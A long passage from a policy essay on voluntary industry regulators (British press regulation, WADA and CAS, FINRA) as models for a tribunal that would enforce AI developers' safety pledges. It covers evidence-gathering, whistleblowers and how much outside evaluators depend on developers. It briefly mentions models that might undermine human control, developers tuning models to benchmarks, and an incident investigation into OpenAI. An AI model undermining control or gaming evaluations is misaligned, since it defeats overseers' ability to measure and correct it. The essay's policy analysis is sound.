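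The next blow, unrelated to hacking, came in January 2011, when PressBoF excluded the titles of Northern & Shell, publisher of the *Daily Express* and *Daily Star*, because the company would no longer pay the levy. The company had also paid nothing from January 2008 to February 2009, but the PCC had kept ruling on its papers. This time the PCC gave new complainants the publisher's contact details and left them to pursue their complaints themselves. The PCC said that the company had left for monetary reasons and that its own 2011 budget was unaffected (Slattery, 2011, *PCC budget not hit by Northern & Shell*).

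The Advertising Standards Authority's levy is also voluntary, but the ASA doesn't know who pays and rules on every advertiser regardless. A newspaper, by contrast, could put itself beyond the PCC's reach by cancelling a payment. PressBoF's minutes, published by Discover Leveson (2011), refer to exploring "every means of bringing the company back within the fold". Having to win back a publisher left the PCC in a weak position to judge anyone. The *Express* did correct a false claim about incapacity benefit that same month, after the fact-checkers at Full Fact pointed it out, but the correction was voluntary.

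On 4 July 2011 the *Guardian* reported that the *News of the World* had hacked the voicemail of Milly Dowler, a 13-year-old who disappeared in 2002 and was later found murdered. The PCC withdrew its 2009 report two days later, and the newspaper closed within the week. The Prime Minister, David Cameron, appointed a judge, Lord Justice Leveson, to lead a public inquiry into the press. Baroness Buscombe, who had chaired the PCC, told the inquiry that she regretted the report and was "never comfortable" putting her name to it (Cooper, 2012, *Buscombe "regrets" PCC phone hacking report*). Judges in two later civil trials also found evidence of hacking at Mirror Group, according to Prospect.

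Leveson reported in November 2012 that the PCC was not really a regulator, although it had presented itself as one. It handled complaints and lacked the independence and powers to do much more.

### The Royal Charter and section 40

Leveson wanted the industry to set up a new body, independent of editors and politicians, and a law providing for checks that the body met the required standard. Cameron welcomed his main findings but, according to the barristers' chambers 5RB, had concerns about using statute. Cross-party talks produced a compromise, a Royal Charter, which is a formal grant from the monarch that doesn't need an act of Parliament. The Charter was granted in October 2013, and ministers cannot change it without a two-thirds vote in both Houses of Parliament.

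The Charter set up the Press Recognition Panel, which assesses whether any regulator that applies meets 29 criteria, including independence, financial sustainability and effective handling of complaints. An industry body that passes becomes an "approved regulator". The Panel does not regulate the press itself or rule on articles.

Approval needed a reward, and section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 was meant to supply one. In England the loser of a lawsuit normally pays most of the winner's legal costs. Section 40 would have changed this for news publishers in two ways:

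- If a publisher belonged to an approved regulator, a claimant who sued instead of using the regulator's cheap arbitration would generally have had to bear their own costs, even if they won.
- If a publisher had stayed outside, it would generally have had to pay the claimant's costs, even if the claimant lost.

A judge could depart from either rule where applying it would be unjust. But a newspaper outside the system could have won a case over a true story and still had to pay the other side's legal costs.

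Publishers strongly opposed the section. Lord Black, who had chaired PressBoF, told the House of Lords that it held "a gun to the head" of a free press, according to his website. In its briefing *Media Bill* (2024), the News Media Association, the publishers' trade body, urged MPs to repeal the section. The government agreed in its *Media Bill supporting documents* that the section could have "a chilling effect on the freedom of the press".

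No government brought section 40 into force, and the *Media Act 2024* repealed it with effect from 24 July that year. Press Gazette's *Media Bill passed* reports that some peers objected. In *Protecting public interest journalism*, the media lawyer Hanna Basha complained that the government had slowly shelved each meaningful reform. Publishers still have a lesser incentive to join an approved regulator, because those outside one can face exemplary damages, which punish outrageous conduct. No national newspaper has joined one in response.

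### IPSO and IMPRESS

The largest publishers replaced the PCC with the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) without waiting for the Panel. IPSO opened in September 2014 and has never sought recognition. A rival, IMPRESS, applied, and the Panel approved it in 2016. The News Media Association challenged the decision in the High Court and lost.

| | IPSO | IMPRESS |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Most national newspapers, and many magazines and local titles | Mostly small, local and online publishers |
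| Funding | Its member publishers, under a five-year settlement agreed in 2024 | Mainly grants from a charitable trust, with fees from members |
| Recognition | None; the Panel says it does not meet the criteria | Approved; the Panel confirmed this again in June 2025 |
| Arbitration of legal claims | Low-cost; compulsory for national newspapers since August 2018 | Compulsory for members and free to claimants |
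| Power to fine | Yes, but never used | Yes, as the Charter requires |

Some prominent publishers belong to neither. The *Guardian*, the *Financial Times*, the *Independent* and the *Evening Standard* handle complaints themselves, according to Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors’ Code breaches in 2025* (2026).

IMPRESS's funding has attracted as much criticism as IPSO's. Much of its early money came from a family trust of Max Mosley, the former head of world motor sport, who had won a privacy case against the *News of the World*. The trust's grants passed through an intermediary charity to keep him at a distance, but national editors were very unlikely to accept a regulator that one of their best-known opponents had helped to fund. Independence from an industry doesn't guarantee that the industry will see a regulator as neutral.

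The case for IMPRESS rests largely on its design. The Press Recognition Panel, which neither publishers nor ministers control, reviewed its rules and a sample of its cases and found that it still meets the Charter criteria (*Third Cyclical Review Confirms Impress Continues to Meet Charter Criteria*, 2025). The Panel invites other publishers to join IMPRESS, reform IPSO until it qualifies, or start a new body. But IMPRESS has never had to rule against a powerful national newspaper, so nobody knows how it would perform if it did.

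### The argument over IPSO's record

IPSO's critics say that it repeats the PCC's faults. *Untrusted and unaccountable* (Sparkes and Chivers, 2026), written for Hacked Off, which campaigns for tougher press regulation, calls IPSO "a complaints body controlled by the press itself". The Panel says that IPSO acts as a de facto trade body. Much of the evidence is statistical, and the two sides quote widely different figures.

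In 2025 IPSO received 6,534 complaints and upheld 53, under 1%. The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process* (2026) found the same for the previous two years. IPSO says 68% of its investigations ended well for the complainant. Both figures are correct, but the 68% covers only investigated complaints and includes settlements. IPSO counted 555 complaints as investigated, but 191 of those were duplicates that it set aside in favour of a lead complaint. Publishers settled 193 of the remaining 364 with the complainant and IPSO upheld 53, which together make 68%.

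Neither figure helps much in deciding whether the judges favour the industry. In 2022 IPSO received more than 25,000 complaints about a single *Sun* column on the Duchess of Sussex. It ruled against the *Sun*, but that one ruling is a tiny fraction of the year's complaints. Settlements include people who accepted what they could get. A better test is how often IPSO upheld the complaints it ruled on. In 2025 it issued decisions on 115 complaints and upheld 46% of them. The *Telegraph* alone breached the code 12 times, including over a front-page claim that one in 12 people in London was an illegal migrant.

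The Complaints Committee, which includes lawyers and other outsiders as well as former editors, does not seem especially reluctant to rule against large newspapers. The critics have a stronger case about the rest of the complaints process. IPSO dismissed 3,785 complaints at the first stage in 2025, and complainants abandoned almost a thousand more. Its rules also limit who may complain about some kinds of article. Sparkes and Chivers put the average wait for an adjudication at five to six months, during which a member of the public typically argues alone against a publisher's lawyers.

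IPSO has modest powers after a ruling. It can make a newspaper print a correction or the ruling itself and decide how prominent it should be, but it can't require an apology. It can fine a publisher up to £1 million, but only after a standards investigation, and as of May 2026 it had never opened one. Sparkes and Chivers, who would have accepted either serious or systemic breaches, blame the threshold for requiring both.

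The nearest thing to a test came in September 2024, when the *Jewish Chronicle* removed a freelancer's articles about the war in Gaza amid allegations that he had fabricated material. IPSO examined the episode until the following spring but did not open a formal standards investigation. It was satisfied that the paper had quickly deleted the articles and apologised. That may well have been proportionate for one small paper that had already admitted fault. It is harder to believe that no publisher has met the threshold for an investigation in almost 12 years.

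The clearest sign of the members' influence is a change in procedure. Until recently IPSO wrote an individual letter to each complainant whose complaint it rejected. It decided that the time would be better spent on complaints that might succeed, and amended its regulations so that it need not always write one. IPSO's *Annual Report 2024* says that the change needed the approval of its board and "a vote by regulated publishers", so the companies that people complain about voted on how much explanation complainants would get. IPSO's reasoning is sensible enough, but the Panel worries that complainants will find it harder to understand or challenge a rejection.

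IPSO's defenders can point to real improvements on the PCC. Publishers now sign contracts, so they can't simply stop paying, as Northern & Shell did under the PCC. Publishers renewed those contracts for five years in 2019 and agreed a new five-year funding settlement in 2024. IPSO can also make a newspaper print a correction where readers will see it. After the *Sun* claimed on its front page in 2016 that the Queen backed Brexit, IPSO made it refer to the ruling on a later front page. A 2023 external review by the former civil servant Sir Bill Jeffrey found that IPSO had "influenced the industry for the better".

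IPSO also helps prevent unwanted press contact. People who don't want reporters to approach them, often after a death, can ask it to circulate a privacy notice. It issued 538 in its first ten years, and in 2024 it upheld no complaint that a newspaper had contacted someone after a notice. A court could hardly do this for grieving families at short notice.

Above all, IPSO argues that it keeps the state out. Lord Faulks, who chaired it until recently, wrote that the concern about section 40 was that Parliament, "and by extension Government", might gain a way to influence or control the press. The Panel answers that the Charter keeps both ministers and publishers at a distance.

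### Why the largest publishers chose the weaker judge

A national newspaper that moved from IPSO to IMPRESS in 2017 would have accepted a code that editors did not control, free arbitration that might attract more claims, and a regulator whose funding it distrusted. The move was supposed to protect it from paying its opponents' legal costs, but ministers had not brought section 40, which provided that protection, into force. If it stayed with IPSO, it would keep a code written by a committee dominated by editors, and a vote on the regulator's rules. A newspaper that sincerely wanted high standards could therefore still have chosen IPSO.

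The publishers may have acted partly on their stated principle. The *Guardian* exposed the hacking scandal and can't easily be accused of wanting to hide it, yet it joined neither body. Some publishers evidently do object to anything that looks like state approval, whatever the safeguards. But principle doesn't explain why IPSO's members gave ground when they did. IPSO made arbitration compulsory for national newspapers in August 2018, three months after MPs came within nine votes of reviving the Leveson Inquiry. The government had cited the coming scheme as a reason to vote against reviving it. The members accepted a somewhat stronger judge while a law was close, and they have not faced a fine since that threat passed.

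Contracts solved only part of the problem of members leaving. A publisher can no longer leave in the middle of a case, but all of them can reconsider when their contracts come up for renewal. Because IPSO expects to negotiate its budget with a handful of large groups every five years, it is under pressure to please them even if none of them threatens to leave. In late 2025, the Panel was still asking what encourages or discourages publishers from taking part in its own system.

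AI developers would find it harder to use the newspapers' best argument, because an order to let outside experts test a model threatens free expression much less than an order about what to print. But they could still lobby as the newspapers did. Dean Ball's plan for competing private regulators would protect any developer that accepts an outside judge from certain lawsuits, a bargain much like section 40's. Parliament passed section 40 in 2013, and for the next 11 years the companies it would have affected lobbied successfully to keep it from taking effect.

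## Taking the judging outside the industry: anti-doping and the Court of Arbitration for Sport

British publishers could accept a weak judge because they paid for it, voted on its rules and could refuse to join the alternative. Olympic sport has tried to give rule-making and judging to separate bodies. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the anti-doping rules and monitors whether sports bodies follow them. If a sports body disputes an accusation that it broke the rules, the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a private tribunal in Lausanne, decides the case.

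The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) was founded in 1999, after police raids at the 1998 Tour de France embarrassed the sports federations that were supposed to be catching doping by their own stars. It is a private foundation under Swiss law. Governments and the Olympic movement fund it equally and share control of its board.

The World Anti-Doping Agency's rulebook, the World Anti-Doping Code, binds sports bodies because they sign it. The signatories include the International Olympic Committee (IOC), the international federations and the national anti-doping agencies. They write the Code into their own rules, which athletes accept in order to compete. Governments can't sign a private document, so they support it through a UNESCO convention.

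An AI tribunal's work would be closer to the anti-doping system's supervision of signatories than to its cases against athletes. A national anti-doping agency tests the athletes in its country, and WADA checks whether the agency does this properly. Similarly, an AI developer runs safety tests on its own models, and a pledge case would be about whether it ran them as promised.

### How WADA checks its signatories

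WADA's *International Standard for Code Compliance by Signatories*, in the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets out how WADA checks compliance. WADA sends each signatory a questionnaire, at most once every three years, and compares the answers with other evidence, such as its database of tests. Failing to return an accurate questionnaire is a breach. WADA can also audit a signatory or follow up on information from whistleblowers, journalists and the public, so it doesn't depend only on what signatories report.

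When WADA finds a failing, it sends the signatory a list of corrections with deadlines: up to three months for critical requirements, six for high-priority ones and nine for the rest. A signatory that misses its deadline gets up to three more months. WADA's staff then refer the matter to the Compliance Review Committee, whose members must be politically neutral and stay out of cases where they have a conflict of interest. After considering the signatory's explanation, the committee can recommend a final extension, normally of four months, or a formal allegation.

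WADA's Executive Committee, where governments and sports bodies both have seats, decides whether to make the allegation. If it disagrees with the reviewers, it must send the case back to them before making its own decision. WADA must publish both the recommendation and the decision within 14 days. This makes it harder for the politicians and sports officials on the committee to bury a case against a friendly country.

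The formal notice names the breach, proposes consequences and lists the conditions for reinstatement. The signatory has 21 days to dispute it and must pay 5,000 Swiss francs towards costs. If the signatory does nothing, the notice becomes final. If it objects, WADA takes the case to CAS and has to prove the breach to three arbitrators on the balance of probabilities. The arbitrators should normally give their reasons within three months of the panel's appointment.

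Disputed consequences don't take effect until CAS orders them, although WADA can ask for interim measures. Since the *Alpine* ruling, FINRA has similarly had to wait before its expulsions take effect.

The process is designed to give signatories time to fix problems. A signatory that broke a critical requirement could use up ten months of deadlines before receiving a formal allegation, and if it fixed the problem in that time it would normally face no consequences. There is a fast track for urgent cases, which an AI tribunal would probably need to use routinely because a developer can release several models in ten months.

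Most cases never reach a hearing. According to figures published by the OECD, WADA identified more than 10,000 necessary corrections in the programme's first few years, and signatories completed over 6,000 of them. In 2019 WADA opened 44 enforcement procedures and referred 15 signatories to the Compliance Review Committee.

### The Russian laboratory data

The biggest test of the process came from Russia. Investigators working for WADA reported in 2016 that the Moscow anti-doping laboratory had recorded positive samples as clean, in a scheme that ran from at least 2011 to 2015. WADA had already declared the Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA) non-compliant in November 2015. WADA needed the laboratory's records to pursue the athletes who had benefited, but the Russian authorities said the records were sealed because of a criminal investigation.

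In September 2018 WADA reinstated RUSADA on condition that WADA received authentic copies of the data. WADA got a copy the following January, and its investigators found that somebody had deleted and altered records, some of them while WADA's team was in Moscow making the copy. Somebody had also planted fake messages to suggest that Grigory Rodchenkov, the former laboratory director who exposed the scheme, had extorted money from athletes.

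The Compliance Review Committee recommended a four-year package, and the Executive Committee adopted it unanimously on 9 December 2019. WADA (2021) later summarised the terms:

- Russia could not host or bid for the Olympics, world championships or other major events, and nobody could fly its flag at them.
- Russian officials could not attend those events or sit on signatories' boards.
- Russian athletes could compete only as neutrals, and only if they showed that the affair had not implicated them.
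- RUSADA would pay a fine of at most $100,000.

RUSADA disputed the package, and WADA took the case to CAS in January 2020. CAS issued its award on 17 December, after receiving more than 48,000 pages of submissions and evidence.

RUSADA argued that it had never validly agreed to the compliance rules, which dated only from April 2018, and that it could not be held responsible for unknown people in a laboratory it did not control. The panel rejected both arguments. It reasoned that RUSADA had remained a signatory without objecting to the new rules, and that a system that let signatories blame their governments would be "toothless". The panel had no doubt that the manipulation was deliberate, and found that high levels of the Russian government were involved.

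Even so, the panel cut the four years to two. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020) gives three reasons. The standard periods for this kind of breach were shorter, at one year or until the next edition of an event. WADA itself had said it meant to cover only one summer and one winter Games. And the panel had to judge whether the penalties as a whole were proportionate. It also excluded the Youth Olympics because it thought the next generation of Russian athletes was very unlikely to have taken part in the scheme.

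Firstpost reported that athletes and anti-doping campaigners condemned the decision. WADA complained that the reasons were "not comprehensively explained", and a law-journal article, *WADA v. RUSADA*, urged CAS to apply proportionality in a "less arbitrary manner". RUSADA (2021) still thought it had been punished for failing to do something it could not do.

The cut was smaller than it looks, however, because the pandemic had moved the Tokyo Olympics to 2021, so two years still covered one summer and one winter Games, as WADA had asked. The exceptions arguably did more to soften the penalty. Russian athletes competed in national colours under the initials of their Olympic committee. Government officials could attend if the host country's head of state invited them, and Vladimir Putin went to the opening of the 2022 Beijing Games as Xi Jinping's guest.

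The ruling on responsibility may be the most useful part for an AI tribunal. A developer that had promised outside testing could not avoid responsibility by blaming a contractor, but its degree of fault would still affect the penalty.

RUSADA is still non-compliant. A 2022 audit found that Russian law did not match the Code, and WADA took a second case to CAS. Russia changed the law in June 2026, and the Russian state news agency РИА Новости, in *Разбирательство WADA и РУСАДА в CAS завершено* (2026), quotes the sports minister as saying that the case would end once the parties had settled the costs. In late November WADA's president, Witold Bańka, accepted the new law but said that reinstatement depended on another audit, which WADA considers too dangerous while the war continues. The Russian sports daily Спорт-Экспресс complains in *У ВАДА больше нет претензий к законам России* (2026) that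 this leaves Russia unable to meet the last condition.

So a private code did get a hostile government to amend a statute, though it took almost four years. The laboratory records are also still useful despite the tampering. On 27 November 2026, the International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges the CAS ADD decision sanctioning four rowers* announced penalties for four Russians, based partly on those records.

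### How independent the court is

The IOC founded CAS in 1984 and at first paid for it. In 1993 Switzerland's highest court accepted CAS as a genuine arbitral tribunal but pointed to its close ties with the IOC. In 1994 sports bodies moved it under a new foundation, the International Council of Arbitration for Sport, which finances CAS and appoints the arbitrators on its list. The IOC, the federations and the national Olympic committees choose a majority of the council's members, who then choose the rest, including some meant to protect athletes' interests.

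Each side picks one arbitrator. When an athlete appeals against a ban, an official appointed by the council normally picks the third, who presides. In compliance cases the first two arbitrators choose the president from a special list, and CAS does not disclose how it compiles that list. In the Russian case the panel may well have been right to hold that this secrecy did not make the people on the list biased, but its own president came from the list.

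Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater, made the best-known challenge to this arrangement. Her federation banned her for two years in 2009 over irregular blood values, and CAS upheld the ban. She argued that CAS favoured federations and that she had never freely agreed to use it, since refusing would have ended her career.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2018 that Claudia Pechstein's arbitration was compulsory, so CAS had to offer the guarantees of a fair trial. It found that CAS had violated her rights by refusing her a public hearing, but rejected her complaint about the arbitrators by five votes to two. The majority accepted that sports organisations had real influence over who got onto the list of arbitrators, but did not think this was enough to show that the individual arbitrators lacked independence. Germany's Constitutional Court also sided with her in 2022 because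 of the missing public hearing, and sent her damages claim back to the courts in Munich.

An athlete who loses at CAS can appeal to the Swiss Federal Tribunal, but only on narrow grounds, and the tribunal seldom reconsiders whether the decision was right. In December 2020 it annulled the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang's eight-year ban because the presiding arbitrator had posted hostile tweets about Chinese people.

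European courts have since demanded more. *Royal Football Club Seraing* concerned a Belgian club that had sold a Maltese financing company a share in the economic value of its players. FIFA, which governs world football, prohibits such deals. It punished the club, and CAS upheld the punishment. Belgian courts then treated CAS's decision as final.

On 1 August 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when a sports dispute concerns economic activity in the EU, a national court must be able to review whether the arbitration award respects the Union's fundamental rules, as EAPIL's *Foreign Arbitral Awards Must Undergo a Second Look in the EU* (2025) explains. The court's press release, *Football* (2025), says that associations generally impose arbitration on clubs and athletes. White & Case's *Court of Justice of the European Union delivers ruling* notes that the judges thought compulsory arbitration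 could still be legitimate, since sport has good reason to want disputes settled uniformly.

Critics think the ruling goes too far. Wolters Kluwer's *Res judicata and “Effective Judicial Review” in (Sports) Arbitration* warns that it invites courts to interfere outside the usual procedures for annulling or enforcing awards. A club could lose in Lausanne and then argue part of its case again at home, and two countries' courts might disagree about the same award. That is a drawback for a system whose main attraction is having one set of rules everywhere.

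CAS therefore separates judging from the body that brings the accusation, but it is not fully independent of sport, because the people who choose its arbitrators come largely from the organisations that most often appear before it. It is still considerably better than the British press system. An AI version could easily go further by giving developers no say over who is on the list of arbitrators.

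### The 23 Chinese swimmers

A separate judge can rule only on the cases it receives. In early 2021, months before the Tokyo Olympics, 23 elite Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug. China's anti-doping agency accepted the explanation that a hotel kitchen had contaminated their food. It did not suspend them, find a violation or announce anything. WADA could have appealed to CAS, but did not. The public learned of the tests only in April 2024, from the *New York Times* and the German broadcaster ARD.

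Travis Tygart, the head of the US Anti-Doping Agency, accused the Chinese agency and WADA of a cover-up. He and other critics argued that contamination normally affects the penalty, and that the Chinese agency should still have provisionally suspended the swimmers and published the cases. Some of the 23 swimmers won medals in Tokyo.

WADA replied that its scientists had found no evidence against the contamination theory. The concentrations were very low, the swimmers had stayed in the same hotel, and some had tested both positive and negative within a short period. Its outside lawyers had advised against an appeal. WADA then asked Eric Cottier, a retired Swiss prosecutor, to review its conduct. He concluded in 2024 that WADA had not favoured China and that its decision not to appeal was reasonable, although he found it curious that WADA had been silent about the Chinese agency's procedural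 lapses. Critics objected that WADA had chosen its own reviewer.

WADA may have been right about the science, but an appeal would have let a CAS panel test the kitchen-contamination explanation and publish its reasons. The dispute three years later would then have been about a ruling instead of a decision that almost nobody knew existed. WADA's compliance process was unlikely to make up for the missing appeal. Under the 2027 rules, WADA will review an agency's decisions not to pursue positive tests, but it will allege non-compliance over a single bad decision only in exceptional cases.

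The affair also showed that government funding brings its own pressure. The United States withheld its 2024 contribution of about $3.6 million, which made its officials ineligible for seats on WADA's governing bodies. Unlike Northern & Shell, the American government wanted a stricter watchdog, but a watchdog that loses money over an unpopular decision has a reason to consider popularity when it makes the next one.

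### Access to competition

Sports bodies accept all this because they want to compete, and athletes can't win an Olympic medal at a rival event. The IOC requires Olympic sports to follow the Code, and every signatory must enforce consequences imposed on another signatory. The CAS panel acknowledged that it had no power over Russian ministers, but it could order the organisers of world championships not to accredit them.

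The pressure is much weaker on organisations that don't need the Olympics. The big American professional leagues, including the National Football League and Major League Baseball, have never signed the Code. They run their own drug programmes, negotiated with the players' unions, and draw large crowds without WADA's approval.

Frontier developers look more like these leagues. A company can sell a model whether or not its rivals consider it in good standing, and customers don't need other developers to recognise the model. Government purchasing and cloud providers could supply part of the missing pressure, but nobody in AI now has authority like the IOC's to withhold something that every developer wants.

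WADA's reach across borders would be harder to achieve with a different model. FINRA has authority only in the American market, but a tribunal for the Seoul commitments would have to judge companies from rival powers. Sport has judged competitors from rival powers for two decades under a privately written code, partly because Russia and China both care a great deal about winning medals.

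## Who may complain, and how a tribunal gets its evidence

The Court of Arbitration for Sport never ruled on the 23 Chinese swimmers because WADA, which could have appealed, decided not to. A tribunal can judge only what someone can bring to it and prove. Optimists about voluntary tribunals expect competitors and the public to notice breaches and complain. People who want legal backing would rather give an investigator power to demand records. Those who distrust the industry worry about who decides which complaints go forward. AI safety pledges are difficult for all three groups because very few people can see a breach.

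### Who may complain to each body

| Body | Who may complain | Cost to the complainant | Anonymity | Can it open a case itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | Companies and non-governmental organisations; consumers, at least in the past | $10,000 to $48,000 on the standard track, with waivers for hardship | No | Yes, about 20–25% of its cases |
| ASA | Anyone | Free | For the public, but not for competitors | Yes |
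| PMCPA | Anyone | Free for the public; a company pays a charge if it loses | For individuals | Yes |
| IPSO | People directly affected; others in limited circumstances | Free | The publisher learns the name, but IPSO can leave it out of the ruling | Only a standards investigation |
| FINRA | Anyone can send a tip | Free | Yes | Yes; its staff bring every disciplinary case |
| WADA | Anyone can report a signatory | Free | Yes | Yes; WADA decides whether to allege a breach |

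It's unclear whether consumers can still file challenges at NAD. BBB National Programs now invites challenges from companies and non-governmental organisations, but its *NAD/NARB Filing Fees to Increase, Effective Feb. 1, 2016* told consumers that they could file free of charge. Clavio and Carrafiello's *How to stop false advertising without filing a federal lawsuit* still lists consumers among possible challengers. This matters little in practice, since no consumer brought any of the cases that NAD closed in 2025.

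IPSO has the narrowest rules of the six. Its regulations let it consider a complaint from someone personally and directly affected by the alleged breach. A third party can complain only to correct a significant inaccuracy, and IPSO must then consider the position of the person most closely involved. A representative group can complain if the alleged breach is significant and affected the group, and there is a substantial public interest in hearing the case.

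A reader can complain that a front-page statistic is wrong, but not that reporters harassed a stranger's family. This limit is defensible because the family may not want the attention. It matters more when an article insults a whole group, since the discrimination clause in the editors' code protects individuals. IPSO ruled on the *Sun*'s column about the Duchess of Sussex after accepting a complaint from two charities, the Fawcett Society and the WILDE Foundation, as representative groups.

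If only people who had been directly and personally harmed could complain, almost nobody could bring a case about an AI pledge, because skipping a safety test harms nobody in particular until something goes wrong. IPSO's rule on inaccuracy would fit better, since it would let anybody challenge a developer's public statement that it had run the test.

A tip to FINRA or WADA also differs from a complaint to NAD or the PMCPA. A NAD challenger argues its own case, sees most of the other side's evidence and can seek an appeal. A FINRA tipster has no right to a ruling and may never learn what happened. An engineer who wanted to stay anonymous would probably prefer to send a tip, but she would depend on the staff to pursue it. Anonymity might not protect her much if only five people knew that the test hadn't happened.

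### Three ways of establishing the facts

In advertising, the accused company must prove its claim, although NAD asks the challenger to explain why the claim is misleading and attach any available evidence.

If this applied to an AI pledge, a developer accused of skipping outside tests would have to produce records of who tested the model, when, and with what access, and would lose if it had none. The tribunal would not need search powers, and the developer could show it confidential material in private, as advertisers do at NAD.

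This works well for a promise to do something and badly for a promise about how dangerous a model is. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a developer may simply have trained its model to do well on the usual benchmarks. If developers had to prove that the risk was below their threshold, an honest one might lose along with a careless one.

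Even a promise to run tests can leave room for dispute. SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its public release but received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. OpenAI could easily prove that outside testing took place, but whether four days would satisfy a pledge to allow it depends on the pledge's wording, and most pledges don't specify a number of days.

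FINRA takes the second approach and compels its members to hand over records and testify. An AI tribunal could write a similar duty into its membership contracts, covering test logs, internal messages and interviews with staff, and treat a refusal as a breach. But FINRA's demands work because a broker who refuses normally loses his career. A developer that refused a voluntary tribunal would lose only its membership, and it might prefer that to handing over its messages.

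The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of what investigators can get by asking. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of them, went to OpenAI to examine its internal records. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they had planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after flagging gaps in the data.

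OpenAI cooperated, and the researchers praised the access they eventually got, but they had to know enough to notice that something was missing. The Press Complaints Commission relied on the *News of the World*'s written answers and did not know enough to notice this. METR now wants outside experts who investigate serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

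The third approach is to audit. The PMCPA mainly uses audits after it has found a breach, as it did with Novo Nordisk, while WADA can audit a signatory before anyone has accused it. Routine audits can find breaches that nobody has complained about, a big advantage where so few people could complain.

AI developers have recently begun to allow something close to this. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly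 defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

Evaluators who work in a developer's offices would have a good chance of noticing that a promised test never ran. But their job is to assess risk, and a developer can break a pledge without making a model noticeably more dangerous. A tribunal that relied on these evaluators would have to ask them specifically whether the developer had kept its pledges, and the access agreement would have to let them give the tribunal what they found.

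For pledges about conduct, I think combining the advertising rule with regular audits would achieve more than copying FINRA's powers, because a voluntary tribunal has nothing comparable to a career-ending ban to enforce its demands.

### Who could bring a case against a developer

The public sees a model's release and its system card, the report a developer publishes alongside it. System cards often give test results with little detail on how the company reached them. A reader can still spot a missing framework, or a system card that omits a test the framework requires. Only staff, contractors and the evaluators the company invites in can see whether anyone ran the test or kept a safeguard switched on.

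Rival developers have a commercial motive to complain, as rival advertisers do, because a company that saves a month by cutting its tests short can release its model first. But rivals know little more than the public does about what happened inside the company. Although they may hear things from people they hire, those recruits normally owe their old employer confidentiality, and a rival that used what they know in a complaint could be sued.

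Users and civil-society groups would have better motives for complaining but no better information. The cases that suit them best are about what a company published or failed to publish. Filing would have to be cheap, because public-interest groups rarely bring cases even at NAD, which waives fees for hardship.

Governments sometimes have good evidence for a complaint. Britain's AI Safety Institute, for example, knew which companies had given it access to their models before the 2024 Seoul summit. But officials who want to keep that access, or want a developer to open an office in London, have reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. A complaint against a foreign company could also look political whatever its merits, as the American campaign over the Chinese swimmers did to some people.

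Employees know the most about a company's conduct and risk the most if they complain. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their allegation that the company punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak said the company cited the way he communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job.

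OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. It said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information but gave no specifics, as Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if OpenAI's account is true, a tribunal would have a problem, because an employee who wants to prove that her company skipped a test will almost always need documents the company regards as sensitive.

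The law offers limited help. As of early December 2026, the most relevant American statute is California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. The act requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so failing to follow one can count as a violation.

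But the act protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not reports to a private industry tribunal. It also doesn't cover contractors or former employees, so it wouldn't protect a former employee who reported that her old company had released a model without the promised tests. A tribunal could partly make up for this by requiring its members to promise in their contracts not to retaliate, or enforce confidentiality agreements, against people who give it evidence.

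### Evaluators' dependence on developers

Outside evaluators have inside knowledge and don't work for the company, which makes them look like the best complainants, but they may be reluctant to complain because they need the company to invite them back. Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

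METR has been unusually open about the effects of this pressure. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI agents internally. Each company could withdraw at any point before it approved the release of its confidential information, and METR would not have disclosed the withdrawal. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out such claims may be good practice anyway, but a company's rival would not have hesitated to make them.

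METR and Redwood similarly admitted that their judgement calls in drafting and redacting their Hugging Face report were shaped by the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents.

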